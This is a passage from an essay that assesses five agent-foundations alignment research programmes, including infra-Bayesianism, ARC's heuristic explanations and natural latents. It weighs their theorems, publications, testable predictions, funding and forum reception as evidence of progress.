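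The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, which starts tiny. If the region contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it plays the action whose worst outcome within the region is best. It repeats the action for a block of rounds, and if the average outcome falls outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume, so there can be only a few. The learner never has to find out about outcomes that Murphy could choose but doesn't.

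Over a million rounds, with blocks of 10,000, this method's shortfall from the best guarantee is on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A refined version ends a block as soon as the outcomes stray far enough from what the learner expected. This reduces the shortfall to the order of 1,000, and no learner can do much better. Both versions run in polynomial time, meaning their computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

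Small changes to the problem remove this advantage. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, as when each outcome divides a fixed total, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is also NP-hard if the actions fill a general shape with flat faces. Learning can be hard even when it is easy to find the best action under a known law. Kosoy's agenda still lacks a prior that is both rich and tractable, so these negative results may matter more to it than the positive one.

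The paper also shows why a count of theorems is becoming a worse measure of progress. Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the hardness results and the weaker bound mostly themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then found the stronger bound, working from their notes. If models can do this routinely, the number of theorems a group proves will depend partly on its access to models and less on how well its members understand alignment.

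### Publishing in an existing field

Infra-Bayesianism and heuristic explanations both have papers at major conferences, which the other three programmes apparently lack. This is probably because both groups write for existing fields. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, published at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2025, extend a quantity that learning theorists already used. Kosoy is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, and describes her PhD and her alignment research as "one and the same". In the same year, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published ARC's early work on rare outputs at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They compared several estimates with a known answer, which any machine learning reviewer can judge.

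Garrabrant and Wentworth mostly developed their ideas in forum posts, using their own vocabulary. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant's main paper on the theory, matches each new idea to its counterpart in Pearl's causal graphs, then departs from Pearl's framework. Orthogonality, for example, corresponds to two variables having no common ancestor. The theory went to a causality journal only after Mayer and Wache helped restate it in terms of random variables. The gap in peer review may therefore reflect the work's presentation as much as its quality.

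Aryal and colleagues built infra-Bayesian agents and published the code. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their work. Workshops usually welcome early research and review it more lightly than main conferences do, so this acceptance counts for less than the COLT paper. The agents are still the clearest case of outsiders turning one of the five theories into software.

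### What counts as outside use

Outsiders have used each programme's work in a different way. Dunbar and Aaronson asked whether ARC's conjecture about circuits could be restated for neural networks, which gives other complexity theorists a problem to work on. Readers tightened the bound in Lorell's theorem on natural latents. Kumar verified Garrabrant's results on Cartesian frames by computer but did not extend them. Mayer applied finite factored sets in a new domain.

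This measure is hard to apply to groups this small, because an outsider who takes the work seriously may soon become a collaborator or member. Mayer later became Garrabrant's co-author. Vinayak Pathak first appeared as a reader who doubted one of Kosoy's basic premises, and he now lists CORAL as his affiliation.

Similar work by others does not show that they used a programme's ideas. Kosoy and Pathak call their framework close in spirit to one by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels and the learner has to guess any one of them. The similarity suggests that learning theorists elsewhere find the question worthwhile, but not that they took it from infra-Bayesianism. Likewise, Huh and his colleagues were not applying Wentworth's theorems in the Platonic representation paper.

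Cartesian frames has the least recorded progress after 2021, mainly because Garrabrant moved on to finite factored sets and no one else has taken it over.

### Whether theorists should be running experiments

Programmes differ most in the column for trained networks and real data, which is also the column theorists are most likely to reject. Alex Altair makes the fullest case for rejecting it in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Altair runs Dovetail, a small research group that works on the mathematics of agents. He says that people often ask him what experiments he plans, and that he finds it hard to see how any would be relevant to his work.

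He argues that agent foundations uses mathematics to study a real phenomenon, powerful artificial agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to create for a test. He thinks current AI systems don't display what he is trying to understand. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, because they know the mathematics of computation and the algorithms that learning systems use, but they don't yet understand what follows from it. He takes the theory of computation as his model. Once people had a good definition of a computer, they could prove facts about all computers without building one, and they worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers.

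The most popular comment on *Agent foundations*, by an anonymous critic, said that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything and that people remember the exceptions. Computation may be one of the few everyday ideas that turned out to have a clean definition. The critic also named two kinds of imperfect agent that theorists could study now, human beings and current AI models. How far either behaves like an agent is a factual question that a theory of agents ought to help answer. Another commenter defended Altair, noting that most experiments come to nothing too, and that information theory and Turing machines both began with somebody thinking.

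A third commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter physicists have no way to study by experiment. Altair answered that he does want a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He had been working for a little over three years, had no theory ready to check, and would not be surprised to need a few more years. This position is more moderate than the essay suggests, because it postpones the tests without ruling them out. Until then, however, a funder cannot tell whether the work is going well.

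Altair's defence fits some of the five programmes better than others. Cartesian frames mainly provides definitions, and it is hard to say what an experiment on them would test. Finite factored sets includes a method for inferring which variable came first, which researchers could already try on existing data, so the programme's empty cell counts against it.

Wentworth and Lorell make predictions that researchers could test now. They expect a system to represent a natural latent if it must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel, because the latent is the smallest mediator. They also expect a system to track the latent if it cannot rely on any single input, because the latent is the largest variable that each part reveals separately. An experimenter could test the first prediction by comparing networks trained with and without a narrow layer. Wentworth's failed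 image editor was a much more ambitious test. The anonymous critic complained that its failure did not seem to worry him, and Wentworth did decide that the project was the mistake and kept the theory.

ARC does best on this measure because it studies neural networks. Even its theory includes claims that a computer experiment could refute. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their estimator's squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. Here L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant that the estimator tracks. With K = 3, doubling the depth should raise this limit eightfold, and doubling the width should cancel the increase. If the relative error consistently grew faster than this limit, the conjecture would be wrong. Nobody can yet test Kosoy's laws or Wentworth's concepts in this way.

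### No effect on decisions so far

None of the five programmes has a known effect on a decision about building or deploying an AI system. In ARC's case, this is partly by design. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes its approach as a backup plan in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he guesses has a 20 to 30 per cent chance of happening. ARC's methods are also far from ready, so a developer deciding whether to release a model like GPT-5.6 has nothing from ARC to use. According to Christiano, nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve simple maths problems. The only way to find out is to run the model.

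### Funding, newcomers and votes

Funders, fellowships and forum readers all give signs of interest in these programmes, but none of these is good evidence of progress.

Of the five programmes, Arb Research names funders only for the learning-theoretic agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Arb Research does not report why they gave money. Kosoy and Pathak thank ARIA and Coefficient Giving for supporting their paper.

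Public statements only partly fill this gap. The UK AI Security Institute's grant scheme, the Alignment Project, lists questions on learning theory that include whether a network can learn some abilities only early in training, and why its errors shrink so regularly as models and computing budgets grow. Those questions are about how networks train and are not closely related to infra-Bayesianism. David Dalrymple, who set up ARIA's programme on safeguarded AI, published a short introduction to imprecise beliefs in July 2026. This suggests he finds the mathematics useful, but it doesn't explain why the agency paid for Kosoy's work.

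Funders pay before the results exist, so even if they gave their reasons, these would usually describe what they hoped for. They may also reasonably fund work they expect to fail. Christiano thinks ARC will probably miss its most ambitious goals, but estimates that all its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Someone who accepted both judgements could still think ARC an excellent use of money.

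Funding decisions are also not independent of one another. Coefficient Giving supports Kosoy's group and also paid for the review that lists it as a funder. The end of funding is no clearer a sign of how much progress a programme made, since MIRI closed its agent foundations team partly because of how much time its leaders thought was left.

Several schemes have brought in newcomers. Kosoy advertised a prize and a fast track into research at ALTER in 2022, and a track in the MATS mentorship programme in 2023. In February 2025 she asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme of her own. The infra-Bayesian agents came out of SPAR, a research programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. Dovetail has run a fellowship. The ILIAD conference series has brought mathematicians and alignment theorists together in Berkeley since 2024.

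These schemes show that a programme can attract people, but not all of them remain supporters. Matolcsi, who came in through MATS, became a critic of infra-Bayesianism and then of ARC. His criticism probably helped both programmes more than another supporter would have, but a count of fellows would not measure that.

Votes on LessWrong are even weaker evidence of progress. On Kosoy's list of posts, the announcement of the paper that COLT published has 77 points, her first paper on bandits has 40 and the one on ambiguous predictions has 30. A post she wrote eight days before the bandit paper, asking which skincare products have evidence behind them, has 120. Altair's essay has 114, the same as Kosoy's main post on infra-Bayesian physicalism. Voters favour posts they can understand and have an opinion about, and the two posts containing the proofs for physicalism have nine points each.
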